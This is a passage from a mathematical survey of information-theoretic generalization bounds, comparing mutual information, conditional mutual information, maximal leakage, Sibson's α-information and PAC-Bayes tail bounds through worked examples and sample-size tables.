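where $h(p)$ is the coin entropy from the event-transfer proof. With 100 training emails there are about $5\times10^{28}$ subsets. The learner fails in about 4% of runs, and each of these failures reveals about 95 bits. The average over all runs is only about 4.1 bits, including the 0.24 bits that show whether the run failed.

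A fixed rule that is wrong on half of all emails fits 100 training emails with probability $2^{-100}$. The event-transfer lemma therefore bounds the failure probability by $(4.1+1)/100$, or 5.1%, compared with a true value of about 4%.

As $n$ grows, the mutual information stays below 5 bits while the failure probability remains at least $1/n$. A bound that depends only on mutual information and $n$ therefore needs at least $1/\delta$ examples to guarantee a failure probability of at most a small $\delta$ for every learner with up to 5 bits. For the required number to grow like $\log(1/\delta)$, the failure probability would have to fall exponentially in $n$.

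Maximal leakage, a stricter measure of dependence, does give exponentially decaying tails, as *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) notes.

### When single examples reveal nothing

Information about the whole training set gives a tail bound, though one that requires many samples. Information about single examples gives no such bound, because it can be exactly zero even when almost every run has a large generalisation gap. Harutyunyan and colleagues' counterexample shows this by extending the earlier example of two fair bits that are informative only together.

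The examples are random binary strings of length $d$, and the number of training examples, $n$, is a power of two. The algorithm outputs a partition $W$ of all $2^d$ strings into blocks of $n$. If the training strings are all different, it picks a random partition that has the training set as one of its blocks. If any string repeats, it picks any partition at random. The loss of $W$ on a string is 1 if the string's block contains an odd number of ones across all its strings, and 0 otherwise, so all strings in a block have the same loss.

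With strings of length three and two training examples, one possible output is:

| Block | Ones in the block | Loss on both strings |
|---|---|---|
| 011, 111 | 5 | 1 |
| 000, 110 | 2 | 0 |
| 001, 100 | 2 | 0 |
| 010, 101 | 3 | 1 |

Half of all strings have loss 1, so the population risk is 0.5. If the training set was the first block, the training error is 1 and the gap is $-0.5$. If it was the second block, the training error is 0 and the gap is $+0.5$.

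The table doesn't show which block was the training set, so every block is equally likely. Every string is therefore still equally likely to have been the first training example, and $I(W;Z_i)=0$ for every $i$. But anyone who learns one training string can look up its block and read off the others. For long strings, the partition carries roughly $(n-1)d$ bits about the training set as a whole.

With only two examples, a gap of 0.5 is not unusual, even for a rule chosen in advance. For a fixed rule, the losses would average out with more examples. Here they cannot, because all $n$ training losses are equal. The training error is 0 or 1 with about equal probability for every $n$. The population risk is the fraction of blocks with an odd number of ones, which is close to 1/2 when the strings are long. So in about half of all runs, the algorithm has no training errors but a true error rate of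 about 50%.

Harutyunyan and colleagues state the result conservatively, as a gap of size at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/2. Their printed theorem omits the absolute value, but their proof uses the absolute gap. The average signed gap is zero, so Bu and colleagues' single-example bound is correct and tight. No similar bound can exist for the squared gap or for the probability of a large gap. Replacing mutual information with another measure of dependence does not help, because $W$ is independent of each individual example.

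The supersample setting is more subtle. Someone who knows $W$ and the two strings in pair $i$ still cannot tell which one the algorithm used, so this version of single-coin information is also zero. Someone who knows all $2n$ strings can try every way of choosing one string from each pair and check whether the chosen strings form a block. With long strings, only the true training set is likely to pass, and it reveals all the coins. For losses in $[0,1]$, Harutyunyan and colleagues show that information about single coins does control the squared gap if the supersample is known:

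$$\mathbb E[G^2]\le\frac{5}{2n}+\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{\tilde Z}\sqrt{2I^{\tilde Z}(W;U_i)}.$$

The bound holds because the output and the supersample nearly determine the gap. They determine the total loss on all $2n$ examples, and the ghosts' share of that total is close to $n$ times the population risk. What remains is approximately the total training loss. When the gap is large, it is therefore possible to tell whether the training examples have lower or higher losses than the ghosts, and so to guess many of the coins better than chance. (The printed proof contains an unjustified step, which treats the other coins as independent of coin $i$ once the output is known. Making the argument above precise proves the bound without that step.)

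### Two examples at a time

Harutyunyan and colleagues also show that information about pairs of training examples is enough. The gap is the average of the $n$ differences $L_\mu(W)-\ell(W,Z_i)$, and squaring it produces $n^2$ products. With a loss in $[0,1]$, the $n$ squares contribute at most $1/n$ in total. Each remaining product involves two different examples. If the rule were independent of the data, the two factors would be independent with mean zero, and so the product would average to zero. Since the product lies between $-1$ and 1, the decoupling lemma limits the effect of dependence on its average to $\sqrt{2I(W;Z_i,Z_k)}$. Adding up gives

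$$\mathbb E[G^2]\le\frac1n+\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i\ne k}\sqrt{2I(W;Z_i,Z_k)}.$$

In the parity example, a pair of training strings has about $d-\log_2n$ bits of mutual information with the partition. The bound is therefore far above 1, as it must be.

Markov's inequality turns the pairwise bound into a tail bound, but one that requires many samples. If we know only the total information $I$, the right-hand side of the pairwise bound can be as large as about $1/n+2\sqrt{I/n}$. The required sample size is then about $4I/(\alpha^4\delta^2)$ when $I$ is large. For $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is 16 million examples per nat, compared with about 1,000 from event transfer.

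The pairwise bound is useful even when the total information is infinite. Frey and colleagues study the Gaussian mean, capping the squared distance at 1 to keep the loss in the required range. Mutual information and CMI are useless here, as before. With 10,000 data points, however, any pair shares only about $1/n=0.0001$ nats of information with the sample mean, so the expected squared gap is at most 0.0142. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a gap of 0.5 or more is at most 5.7%.

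Using larger blocks of examples does not in general remove the need for many samples when $\delta$ is small. Harutyunyan and colleagues' counterexample applies only to single examples, but Frey and colleagues' impossibility result also covers blocks of two or more. It rules out bounds that shrink fast and depend logarithmically on $1/\delta$.

### How contrived is the parity example?

The algorithm in the counterexample hides the training set in a partition, which nobody would do to train a real classifier. Harutyunyan (2023) acknowledges in *On Information Captured by Neural Networks* that the algorithm is designed to capture only information about examples jointly, so single-example tail bounds may still be possible for specific algorithms. He also notes that the training error in the counterexample sometimes exceeds the true error, which is rare in practice.

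If the training error never exceeds the true error, the gap is never negative and equals its own absolute value. Bu and colleagues' bound then controls the absolute gap too, and Markov's inequality gives

$$\mathbb P(|G|>\alpha)\le\frac1{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{2\sigma^2I(W;Z_i)}.$$

Any algorithm that always fits its training data perfectly satisfies the condition. Read literally, the condition is strict, since even a rule fixed in advance has a training error above its true error in about half of all samples. But small violations do little harm, because

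$$\mathbb E|G|=\mathbb E[G]+2\,\mathbb E[\max(-G,0)].$$

The last term is twice the average amount by which the training error exceeds the true error, counting zero when it does not.

For ordinary training methods, this seems to resolve the problem raised by the parity example, but it does not reduce the number of samples needed to rule out rare failures. The deterministic learner with the $5\times10^{28}$ subsets never makes a training error, so it satisfies the condition. Its information about single examples adds up to at most 5 bits, yet it still fails with probability at least $1/n$.

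### Raising confidence by repetition

A standard way to make failures rarer is to run the algorithm several times and keep the best result. Steinke and Zakynthinou remark that this almost always works. Bassily, Moran and colleagues analyse this method for an algorithm whose output, given $n_0$ examples, has true error at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least 1/2.

Run the algorithm on $k=\lceil\log_2(2/\delta)\rceil$ separate training sets. The probability that every run fails is at most $2^{-k}\le\delta/2$. Then measure the error of all $k$ outputs on a fresh validation set and return the output with the lowest error. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, a validation set of size

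$$\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\log\frac{4k}{\delta}$$

estimates all $k$ error rates to within $\tau$, except with probability $\delta/2$. The selected output then has a true error of at most $\varepsilon+2\tau$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The published theorem bounds the error by $\varepsilon$, without the extra $2\tau$. The validation set size in its statement corresponds to $\tau=\varepsilon$, for which the standard argument guarantees an error of at most $3\varepsilon$. The proof gives a larger size, corresponding to $\tau=\varepsilon/2$, which reduces the guaranteed bound to $2\varepsilon$. The logarithmic dependence on $1/\delta$ is unaffected.

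To see how many examples repetition needs, take an algorithm that always fits its training data perfectly and has 10 nats of mutual information at every sample size. The event-transfer bound for such algorithms, $\mathbb P(L_\mu(W)>\alpha)\le(I+\log2)/(n\alpha)$, requires 214 examples to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with probability 1/2. With $\tau=0.05$, repetition then guarantees an error of at most 0.2. The last column gives the number of examples the same bound needs to guarantee an error of at most 0.2 from a single run.

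| Failure probability $\delta$ | Runs | Validation examples | Total with repetition | Single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 1,235 | 2,519 | 1,070 |
| 0.001 | 11 | 2,139 | 4,493 | 53,466 |
| 0.000001 | 21 | 3,650 | 8,144 | about 53 million |

At $\delta=0.05$ repetition wastes data, but at $\delta=10^{-6}$ it reduces the number of samples required by a factor of more than 6,000. However, repetition can require up to 21 training runs, and each run uses only 214 examples, so the final rule may be worse than one trained on all the data.

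The information grows as well. If one run has at most $b$ bits of mutual information with its data, Bassily, Moran and colleagues bound the information of the whole $k$-run procedure by $kb+\log_2k$ bits. For 11 runs at 10 nats each, this is 112 nats. With that figure, the tail bound gives a weaker guarantee than it does for a single run, although the procedure is far more reliable. The improvement in reliability comes from the validation set, whose examples are independent of all $k$ candidate rules.

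Repetition also changes the algorithm. The new guarantee applies to the procedure that trains $k$ rules and selects one. A single run of the original algorithm still fails as often as before, so the guarantee does not contradict the lower bounds. Nor does it help someone who has already trained one model find out whether that run failed. They can check by testing the model on fresh data, where Hoeffding's inequality applies.

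## Dependence measures with a logarithmic cost in confidence

Mutual information is the mean of the information density $\imath(W,S)$, the log-likelihood ratio of the joint distribution of $W$ and $S$ to the product of their marginals. If a bound uses only this mean, rare runs may still have a very high density, so the required sample size includes a factor of $1/\delta$. If we limit the upper tail of the density instead, the required sample size grows only with $\log(1/\delta)$.

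### Max-information

Suppose that no event involving the data and the output is more than $e^k$ times as likely as it would be if the two were independent. The smallest such $k$ is the max-information, which is also the largest value that the information density can take. A large gap is one such event. By Hoeffding's inequality its probability under independence is at most $2e^{-n\alpha^2/2\sigma^2}$, so

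$$\mathbb P(|G|>\alpha)\le 2e^{\,k-n\alpha^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ gives the sample size

$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2}{\alpha^2}\left(k+\log\frac2\delta\right).$$

With $k=0$ this is exactly the benchmark for an output chosen without the data. Dependence adds $k$ to the bracket, however small $\delta$ is.

For a deterministic algorithm that returns $w$, the density is $\log(1/P_W(w))$, so the rarest output determines the max-information. Suppose that one of the spam filter's 1,024 words predicts spam so well that the filter returns it on 99.9% of training sets, and that the other words share the remaining 0.1% equally. The filter's mutual information is then only 0.0148 nats, but its max-information is 13.8 nats, twice what it would be if the filter returned every word equally often. A deterministic algorithm with infinitely many possible outputs has infinite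 max-information, because some outputs must be arbitrarily rare.

The $\tau$-approximate max-information relaxes this measure by ignoring a small probability $\tau$. It is the smallest $k$ for which every event satisfies $p\le e^k\nu+\tau$, where $p$ is the event's true probability and $\nu$ its probability under independence. With $\tau=0.001$, the favourite-word filter has a $k$ of only 0.001 nats. At $\delta=0.05$, the bracketed term in the sample-size formula is then 3.71, compared with 3.69 for an independent output. But with this $\tau$, the bound on the failure probability can never be below 0.001.

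Computing max-information requires the full joint distribution of data and output, but differential privacy gives an upper bound without it. If replacing one example changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, then replacing all $n$ examples changes it by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon n}$, so the max-information is at most $\varepsilon n$. For the 0–1 loss, the tail bound decays exponentially in $n$ whenever $\varepsilon<2\alpha^2$. With $\alpha=0.1$, that means $\varepsilon<0.02$.

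### Maximal leakage

Max-information takes the worst case over both data sets and outputs. Maximal leakage takes the worst case over data sets only, and averages over outputs:

$$\mathcal L(S\to W)=\log\mathbb E_W\Big[\sup_s e^{\imath(W,s)}\Big].$$

The quantity $\mathcal L$ also has a meaning outside learning theory. Over all features of the training set, $e^{\mathcal L}$ is the largest factor by which seeing $W$ can improve the chance of guessing the feature in one attempt.

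To prove a tail bound, write the true probability of a large gap as an average under independence, weighted by the density ratio $e^{\imath}$. For each output $w$, replace the weight by its largest value over data sets. What remains is the probability that the fixed rule $w$ has a large gap, which Hoeffding's inequality limits equally for every $w$. Therefore

$$\mathbb P(|G|>\alpha)\le 2e^{\,\mathcal L-n\alpha^2/2\sigma^2},$$

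and the sample-size formula is the same as before, with $\mathcal L$ in place of $k$.

When there are finitely many outputs, $e^{\mathcal L}$ is the sum, over outputs, of the largest probability that any data set gives that output. For a deterministic algorithm, this is the number of outputs that can occur. The leakage of the favourite-word filter is therefore $\log1024$, and the tail bound equals the union bound. To compute leakage, we need to know how the algorithm responds to each possible data set, but not how likely each data set is. The drawback is that leakage does not fall when the problem is easy, whereas mutual information falls almost to zero.

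Leakage improves on counting when the algorithm is randomised. Suppose that each email has a score distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The algorithm averages the scores of its 100 training emails, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, and uses the result as its threshold. There are infinitely many outputs, but the leakage is

$$\log\left(1+\frac{1}{0.1\sqrt{2\pi}}\right)\approx1.61\text{ nats}.$$

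The mutual information is about 0.04 nats. The max-information is infinite, because a very high threshold is vastly more likely when the average score is close to 1 than overall. Such thresholds are so rare that they hardly affect the leakage.

Leakage is infinite for a deterministic algorithm with infinitely many outputs. It is also infinite for the noisy average if its range is unbounded, as with Gaussian data, because every possible threshold is then highly likely for some data set.

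### Orders between one and infinity

Sibson's α-mutual information connects mutual information to maximal leakage through a parameter called the order. The literature writes the order as α, but here α is the tolerated gap, so the order will be $r>1$. It is defined as

$$I_r(S;W)=\frac r{r-1}\log\mathbb E_W\Big[\big(\mathbb E_S\,e^{r\,\imath(W,S)}\big)^{1/r}\Big],$$

where the averages treat $W$ and $S$ as independent. As $r$ tends to 1 it becomes the mutual information, and as $r$ tends to infinity it becomes the maximal leakage. It never decreases as $r$ grows, so it is infinite whenever the mutual information is.

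Esposito, Gastpar and Issa derived a tail bound from it. The proof follows the one for leakage, but instead of replacing the density ratio by its largest value, it uses Hölder's inequality. For each fixed $w$, the weighted probability of a large gap is at most

$$\mathbb P_S(\text{large gap for }w)^{1-1/r}\,\big(\mathbb E_S\,e^{r\,\imath(w,S)}\big)^{1/r}.$$

Inserting Hoeffding's inequality and averaging over $w$ gives

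$$\mathbb P(|G|>\alpha)\le\left(2e^{\,I_r-n\alpha^2/2\sigma^2}\right)^{1-1/r},$$

and therefore

$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2}{\alpha^2}\left(I_r+\log2+\frac r{r-1}\log\frac1\delta\right).$$

The multiplier of $\log(1/\delta)$ falls as the order $r$ grows, from 11 at $r=1.1$ to 2 at $r=2$, and approaches 1. Hellström and Durisi (2020) point out in *Generalization Error Bounds via mth Central Moments of the Information Density* that the bound becomes vacuous at $r=1$, so it does not give a better guarantee for mutual information itself.

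For a deterministic algorithm, $I_r$ equals $\frac r{r-1}\log\sum_wP_W(w)^{1/r}$, which depends only on the probability of each output. The table gives the results for the favourite-word filter. The last two columns show the full bracketed factor that multiplies $2\sigma^2/\alpha^2$ in the sample size, using the sharpest event-transfer formula for mutual information.

| Measure | Value in nats | Cost of confidence | Bracket at $\delta=0.05$ | Bracket at $\delta=10^{-6}$ |
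|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.0148 | $I/\delta$ | 4.99 | about 14,850 |
| Order 1.1 | 0.029 | $11\log(1/\delta)$ | 33.7 | 153 |
| Order 1.5 | 0.286 | $3\log(1/\delta)$ | 9.97 | 42.4 |
| Order 2 | 1.40 | $2\log(1/\delta)$ | 8.08 | 29.7 |
| Order 5 | 5.22 | $1.25\log(1/\delta)$ | 9.66 | 23.2 |
| Maximal leakage | 6.93 | $\log(1/\delta)$ | 10.6 | 21.4 |
| Max-information | 13.8 | $\log(1/\delta)$ | 17.5 | 28.3 |

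At $\delta=0.05$, mutual information gives the best result in the table because it is so small that dividing it by $\delta$ worsens the result only slightly. At $\delta=10^{-6}$, it gives by far the worst result and leakage gives the best. We can choose the order to suit $\delta$ without penalty, since the formula does not depend on the training set.

Information of intermediate order can be finite even when leakage is infinite. Suppose a deterministic algorithm returns its $j$-th output with probability $2^{-j}$, for $j = 1, 2, \ldots$. Its leakage is infinite, but its mutual information is 1.39 nats and its order-2 information is 1.76 nats.

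### Guarantees that vary from run to run

All these formulas describe the algorithm by a single number. It is also possible to let the guarantee depend on the information density of the particular run. Hellström and Durisi start from an exponential inequality that holds for every fixed $\lambda$:

$$\mathbb E\left[\exp\left(\lambda G-\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2n}-\imath(W,S)\right)\right]\le1.$$

The proof has two steps. First, if the rule is chosen without the data, the average of $e^{\lambda G}$ is at most $e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2n}$, so the inequality holds under independence without the last term in the exponent. Second, subtracting $\imath$ in the exponent divides by the density ratio, which cancels the change from the independent distribution to the true one.

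By Markov's inequality, the exponential exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. For a fixed positive $\lambda$, it follows that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$G\le\frac{\imath(W,S)+\log(1/\delta)}\lambda+\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2n}.$$

The best $\lambda$ depends on $\imath(W,S)$, which varies from run to run, whereas the inequality requires a $\lambda$ fixed in advance. Hellström and Durisi originally optimised $\lambda$ anyway, which gave

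$$|G|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}n\left(\imath(W,S)+\log\frac1\delta\right)}.$$

In *Corrections to “Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density”*, Hellström and Durisi identify this step as an error and also strengthen a technical condition on the distributions. The same step appears in their conference paper on central moments. The printed bound itself is false, at least for large $\delta$. For example, if a fixed rule has an error rate of 50% and there is a single training email, the training error is 0 or 1, so the gap always has size 0.5. With $\delta=0.7$, however, the printed bound implies that the gap is at most 0.42 in at least 30% of runs.

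One repair uses the trick that handled the squared gap in the CMI proof, which was to average over a Gaussian $\lambda$ instead of choosing one. For any $v$ between 0 and 1, this gives

$$\mathbb E\left[\exp\left(\frac{vnG^2}{2\sigma^2}-\imath(W,S)\right)\right]\le\frac1{\sqrt{1-v}}.$$

Choosing $v=1-1/n$ and applying Markov's inequality shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$G^2\le\frac{2\sigma^2}{n-1}\left(\imath(W,S)+\log\frac{\sqrt n}\delta\right).$$

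The repair adds $\frac12\log n$ to the bracket, or about 2.3 nats for 100 emails. For the favourite-word filter, the density is 0.001 nats on 99.9% of training sets, so the bound is nearly as good as for an independent output. On the other 0.1%, the density is 13.8 nats and the bound is correspondingly weaker.

### The link to PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound comes from the same exponential inequality. Given the training set, the average of the information density over the algorithm's own randomness is the divergence $D(P_{W|S}\|P_W)$ of its output distribution on this data set from its overall output distribution. Jensen's inequality lets us take this average inside the exponential. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over training sets, then,

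$$\mathbb E[G^2\mid S]\le\frac{2\sigma^2}{n-1}\left(D(P_{W|S}\|P_W)+\log\frac{\sqrt n}\delta\right).$$

A bound on the average squared gap implies a PAC-Bayes bound of the usual kind, because the square of the average gap is never larger than the average squared gap. It also rules out the cancellation in the coin-tossing filter, because positive and negative gaps both add to the average squared gap.

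This bound pays $\log(1/\delta)$ plus the realised divergence, meaning the one for the training set that the algorithm actually received. The mean of that divergence over training sets is $I(S;W)$. If we know only the mean, Markov's inequality guarantees that the divergence is at most $2I/\delta$, except with probability $\delta/2$. Allowing the PAC-Bayes bound to fail with probability $\delta/2$ as well gives

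$$\mathbb E[G^2\mid S]\le\frac{2\sigma^2}{n-1}\left(\frac{2I}\delta+\log\frac{2\sqrt n}\delta\right).$$

Bassily, Moran and colleagues' PAC-Bayes proof reaches $I/\delta$ by using Markov's inequality twice. It first applies the inequality to an exponential, which adds only a term logarithmic in $1/\delta$. It then applies the inequality to the divergence itself, which introduces the factor $1/\delta$.

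The overall output distribution $P_W$ depends on the unknown data distribution, so a user normally cannot compute the realised divergence. The solution is to replace $P_W$ by a prior $Q_W$. The exponential inequality still holds with $Q_W$ in the density ratio, because its proof only needs the reference output to be independent of the data. An unsuitable prior makes the bound looser but not invalid. On average the divergence becomes

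$$\mathbb E_S\big[D(P_{W|S}\|Q_W)\big]=I(S;W)+D(P_W\|Q_W),$$

so $P_W$ is the best prior on average, and the last term is the cost of using another.

With a uniform prior over the 1,024 words, the favourite-word filter has a divergence of ln 1,024, or 6.93 nats, on every training set. The same logarithm appears in the union bound. If someone guesses the best word beforehand, the prior can give half of its probability to that guess and spread the other half evenly over all the words. The divergence is then 0.69 nats when the filter returns the guessed word and 7.6 nats when it returns any other.

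The prior has to be independent of the examples used in the bound. Otherwise we could set it equal to the algorithm's output distribution given the training set, and the divergence would be zero even for an algorithm that memorises every example. The divergence is infinite if the algorithm gives positive probability to a set of outputs that has zero probability under the prior. It is therefore infinite for a deterministic algorithm with real-valued weights under any continuous prior.

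### Using more than the mean

Between knowing only the mean of the information density and knowing its maximum, we might know some of its moments. Let $M_t$ be the $t$-th root of the average of $|\imath(W,S)-I|^t$, so that $M_2$ is the standard deviation. Markov's inequality applied to the $t$-th power shows that, except with probability $\delta/2$, the density is at most $I+M_t/(\delta/2)^{1/t}$. Inserting this threshold into the inequality $p\le\mathbb P(\imath>\gamma)+e^\gamma\nu$ from the event-transfer argument gives Hellström and Durisi's bound as a sample size:

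$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2}{\alpha^2}\left(I+\frac{M_t}{(\delta/2)^{1/t}}+\log\frac4\delta\right).$$

(Their main statement has $\log(2/\delta)$, but it relies on the faulty step. This version comes from their alternative derivation, which does not.)

If we can control higher moments, they make the dependence on $\delta$ weaker. For the favourite-word filter at $\delta=10^{-6}$, the bracket is about 634 using the standard deviation and 108 using the fourth moment. As $t$ tends to infinity, $M_t$ becomes the largest deviation from the mean, and the bracket falls to 29. Computing any of these moments requires the distribution of the density, so in practice we need an algorithm simple enough to analyse by hand.

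### Conditioning on a supersample

When the mutual information is infinite, the measures of higher order are infinite too. The supersample removes the problem for them as it did for mutual information. Hellström and Durisi replace the information density by a conditional version, the log-likelihood ratio of output and coins once the supersample $\tilde Z$ is known. This never exceeds $n\log2$. For a loss in $[0,1]$, they bound the difference $\hat G$ between the ghosts' average loss and the training loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

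$$|\hat G|\le\sqrt{\frac2n\left(I_r(W;U\mid\tilde Z)+\log2+\frac r{r-1}\log\frac1\delta\right)}.$$

Since the ghosts are fresh examples, Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a bound on the true gap. For an overall failure probability of $\delta$, we apply the bound above with $\delta/2$ and add $\sqrt{\log(4/\delta)/2n}$.

As $r$ tends to infinity, $I_r(W;U\mid\tilde Z)$ becomes the conditional maximal leakage. Hellström and Durisi prove that this is never larger than the ordinary leakage. For a deterministic algorithm, the conditional leakage is the logarithm of the largest number of different outputs that the coins can produce from one supersample. The learner that returns the lowest spam score can produce at most $n+1$ different outputs, so its conditional leakage is at most $\log(n+1)$, or 4.62 nats for 100 emails, although its ordinary leakage is infinite.

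This learner's conditional order-2 information is at most 1.76 nats for every sample size $n$ and every distribution, because its outputs, given the supersample, have probabilities of $1/2$, $1/4$, $1/8$ and so on until the list ends. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$, the resulting bound requires about 11,400 emails, compared with over 600 million for the CMI tail bound.

For a more complicated algorithm, the output distribution given $\tilde Z$ is impractical to compute even for one supersample. The algorithm would have to run once for every possible sequence of coins, or about $10^{30}$ times for 100 pairs. Hellström and Durisi therefore allow a substitute prior here too, which may depend on all $2n$ examples in the supersample but not on the coins.

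Evaluated CMI has a high-probability version as well. As before, let $\Lambda$ be the table of the output's losses on the supersample. Hellström and Durisi prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the supersample and the coins,

$$\mathbb E\big[\hat G\mid\tilde Z,U\big]\le\sqrt{\frac2{n-1}\left(D(P_{\Lambda|\tilde Z,U}\|P_{\Lambda|\tilde Z})+\log\frac{\sqrt n}\delta\right)}.$$

This bound averages over the algorithm's randomness, so it is a PAC-Bayes bound. Its divergence covers the whole table of losses. A version with a separate term for each pair would be subject to the limits that Harutyunyan and colleagues established for single-example tail bounds.

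In classification, this divergence has a useful limit that does not depend on the algorithm. If at most $K$ different loss tables are possible for a given supersample, the average of the density ratio is at most $K$. By Markov's inequality, the realised divergence is then at most $\log K+\log(1/\delta)$, except with probability $\delta$. For two labels and a class of rules with VC dimension $d$, a standard counting argument shows that $K\le(2en/d)^d$ when $2n\ge d$, so the divergence is at most

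$$d\log\frac{2en}d+\log\frac1\delta.$$

Hellström and Durisi prove a more general result for any finite number of labels, using the Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to more than two labels. The bound for two labels covers the threshold learner that hides its training set in the low-order digits. For 100 pairs, this learner's CMI is close to 69 nats, but thresholds have VC dimension 1, so the divergence of the learner's losses is at most 6.3 nats plus $\log(1/\delta)$.

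### General change-of-measure methods

Two more recent papers derive many of these results from a single inequality. Chu and Raginsky, in *A Unified Framework for Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2023), use one about ordinary non-negative numbers:

$$xy\le x\sqrt{2\log(1+x)}+e^{y^2}-1.$$

Let $x$ be the density ratio $e^{\imath}$, computed with any prior, and let $y$ be the absolute gap divided by $\sigma\sqrt{6/n}$. Under independence, the average of $e^{y^2}$ is at most 2. Averaging both sides under independence therefore gives a bound on the expected absolute gap:

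$$\mathbb E|G|\le\sigma\sqrt{\frac{12}n}\left(\mathbb E\sqrt{\log(1+e^{\imath})}+1\right).$$

The square root inside the average reduces the influence of rare runs with a very high density, so this bound can be finite even when the mutual information is infinite. The density must still exist, so the bound does not apply to a deterministic algorithm that copies continuous data into its output.

The same choice of $y$ gives a single-draw bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

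$$|G|\le\sigma\sqrt{\frac6n}\left(\sqrt{\log(1+e^{\imath})}+\sqrt{\log\frac2\delta}\right).$$

Chu and Raginsky give the term as $\log(1/\delta)$ because their proof bounds the average of $e^{y^2}$ by 1, but that average is never below 1. The correct bound is 2, which changes the term to $\log(2/\delta)$. Squaring the gap avoids the problem of choosing $\lambda$ after the run. They also prove a PAC-Bayes bound on the average absolute gap given the training set, so large positive and negative gaps cannot cancel there either.

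The main advantage of their method is that it can compare the output with the prior through a series of increasingly fine approximations, such as weights rounded to more and more digits, instead of in one step. Each step contributes its information multiplied by the size of the change in the rule, so information about tiny details adds little to the bound. However, its constants are larger. The version that Chu and Raginsky derive for mutual information bounds the expected absolute gap of the original spam filter by 0.81, whereas Xu and Raginsky's bound gives 0.195.

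Liu, Fan and Gündüz, in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities*, extend the two-coin comparison from the event-transfer lemma to a whole family of divergences. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, the $f$-divergence is the average of $f(e^{\imath})$ under independence. Recording only whether the gap is large cannot increase it, so

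$$\nu f\!\left(\frac p\nu\right)+(1-\nu)f\!\left(\frac{1-p}{1-\nu}\right)\le D_f.$$

Taking $f(t)=t\log t$ gives Issa and colleagues' bound, and $f(t)=t^2-1$ gives a bound in terms of the $\chi^2$-divergence:

$$p\le\nu+\sqrt{\nu(1-\nu)\,\chi^2}.$$

The $\chi^2$-divergence is never more than $e^{\mathcal L}-1$ and can be much smaller. For the threshold with Gaussian noise, it is about 0.083, while $e^{\mathcal L}-1$ is 3.99. At $\delta=0.05$, the bracket in the sample size is 4.90 with the $\chi^2$ bound and 5.30 with the leakage bound. But like the order-2 bound, the $\chi^2$ bound has a confidence term of roughly $2\log(1/\delta)$, so at $\delta=10^{-6}$ the leakage bound is better, with a bracket of 16.1 compared with 25.8. Computing the $\chi^2$-divergence requires the joint distribution, and the divergence is infinite if the density ratio has no finite second moment under independence.

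Another member of the family, the hockey-stick divergence, improves the bound based on the tail of the information density. For a threshold $\gamma$ on the density ratio, Liu, Fan and Gündüz prove

$$p\le\gamma\nu+E_\gamma,\qquad E_\gamma=\mathbb E\big[\max(1-\gamma e^{-\imath},0)\big],$$

where the average is over the true joint distribution. The earlier inequality counted every run above the threshold in full, whereas a run just above it adds almost nothing to $E_\gamma$. They also show that $E_\gamma\le\tau$ holds exactly when the $\tau$-approximate max-information is at most $\log\gamma$.

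This equivalence is useful for approximate differential privacy, which allows the usual bound, a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, to be exceeded by a small probability $\eta$. An algorithm that publishes its whole training set with probability $\eta$, and otherwise returns a fixed rule, meets this definition. With continuous data, its mutual information and maximal leakage are both infinite, but its $\eta$-approximate max-information is almost zero.

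Using an earlier result on max-information, Liu, Fan and Gündüz obtain a tail bound for every such algorithm with $\varepsilon\le1/2$ and $0<\eta<\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb P(|G|\ge\alpha)\le2e^{\,c_2(\varepsilon^2n+n\sqrt{\eta/\varepsilon})-n\alpha^2/2\sigma^2}+e^{-\varepsilon^2n}+c_1n\sqrt{\eta/\varepsilon}.$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ do not depend on the algorithm, but the paper does not give their values. The exponent contains $\varepsilon^2n$ where the simple argument for pure differential privacy gave $\varepsilon n$, so $\varepsilon$ can be of the same order as $\alpha$ instead of $\alpha^2$. The last term is more restrictive, because it is small only if $\eta$ is far below $\varepsilon/n^2$, which is one in a billion for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 10,000 examples.

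## How many samples the bounds require

The tail bounds give very different sample sizes. Suppose the loss lies in $[0,1]$, the tolerated gap is $\alpha=0.1$, and the algorithm has 10 nats of information, measured as each bound defines it. The table shows how many examples are enough to keep the probability of a larger gap at or below $\delta$.

| Assumption and method | Sample size | $\delta=0.05$ | $\delta=0.001$ |
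|---|---|---|---|
| Output independent of the data | $50\log\frac2\delta$ | 185 | 381 |
| 10 nats of max-information or maximal leakage, or a union bound over $e^{10}$ rules | $50\left(10+\log\frac2\delta\right)$ | 685 | 881 |
| 10 nats of order-2 information | $50\left(10+\log2+2\log\frac1\delta\right)$ | 835 | 1,226 |
| 10 nats of mutual information, sharpest event transfer | $50\left(\frac{10}\delta+\log\frac2\delta+1\right)$ | 10,235 | 500,431 |
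| 10 nats of mutual information, event-transfer lemma | $50\left(\frac{10+\log2}\delta+\log2\right)$ | 10,728 | 534,693 |
| 10 nats of mutual information, Xu and Raginsky | $200\left(\frac{10}\delta+\log\frac2\delta\right)$ | 40,738 | 2.0 million |
| 10 nats of CMI, Steinke and Zakynthinou | $\frac{3{,}200}\delta$ | 64,000 | 3.2 million |
| 10 nats of mutual information, Markov's inequality on the absolute gap | $\frac{50(10+\log2)}{\delta^2}$ | 213,863 | 535 million |

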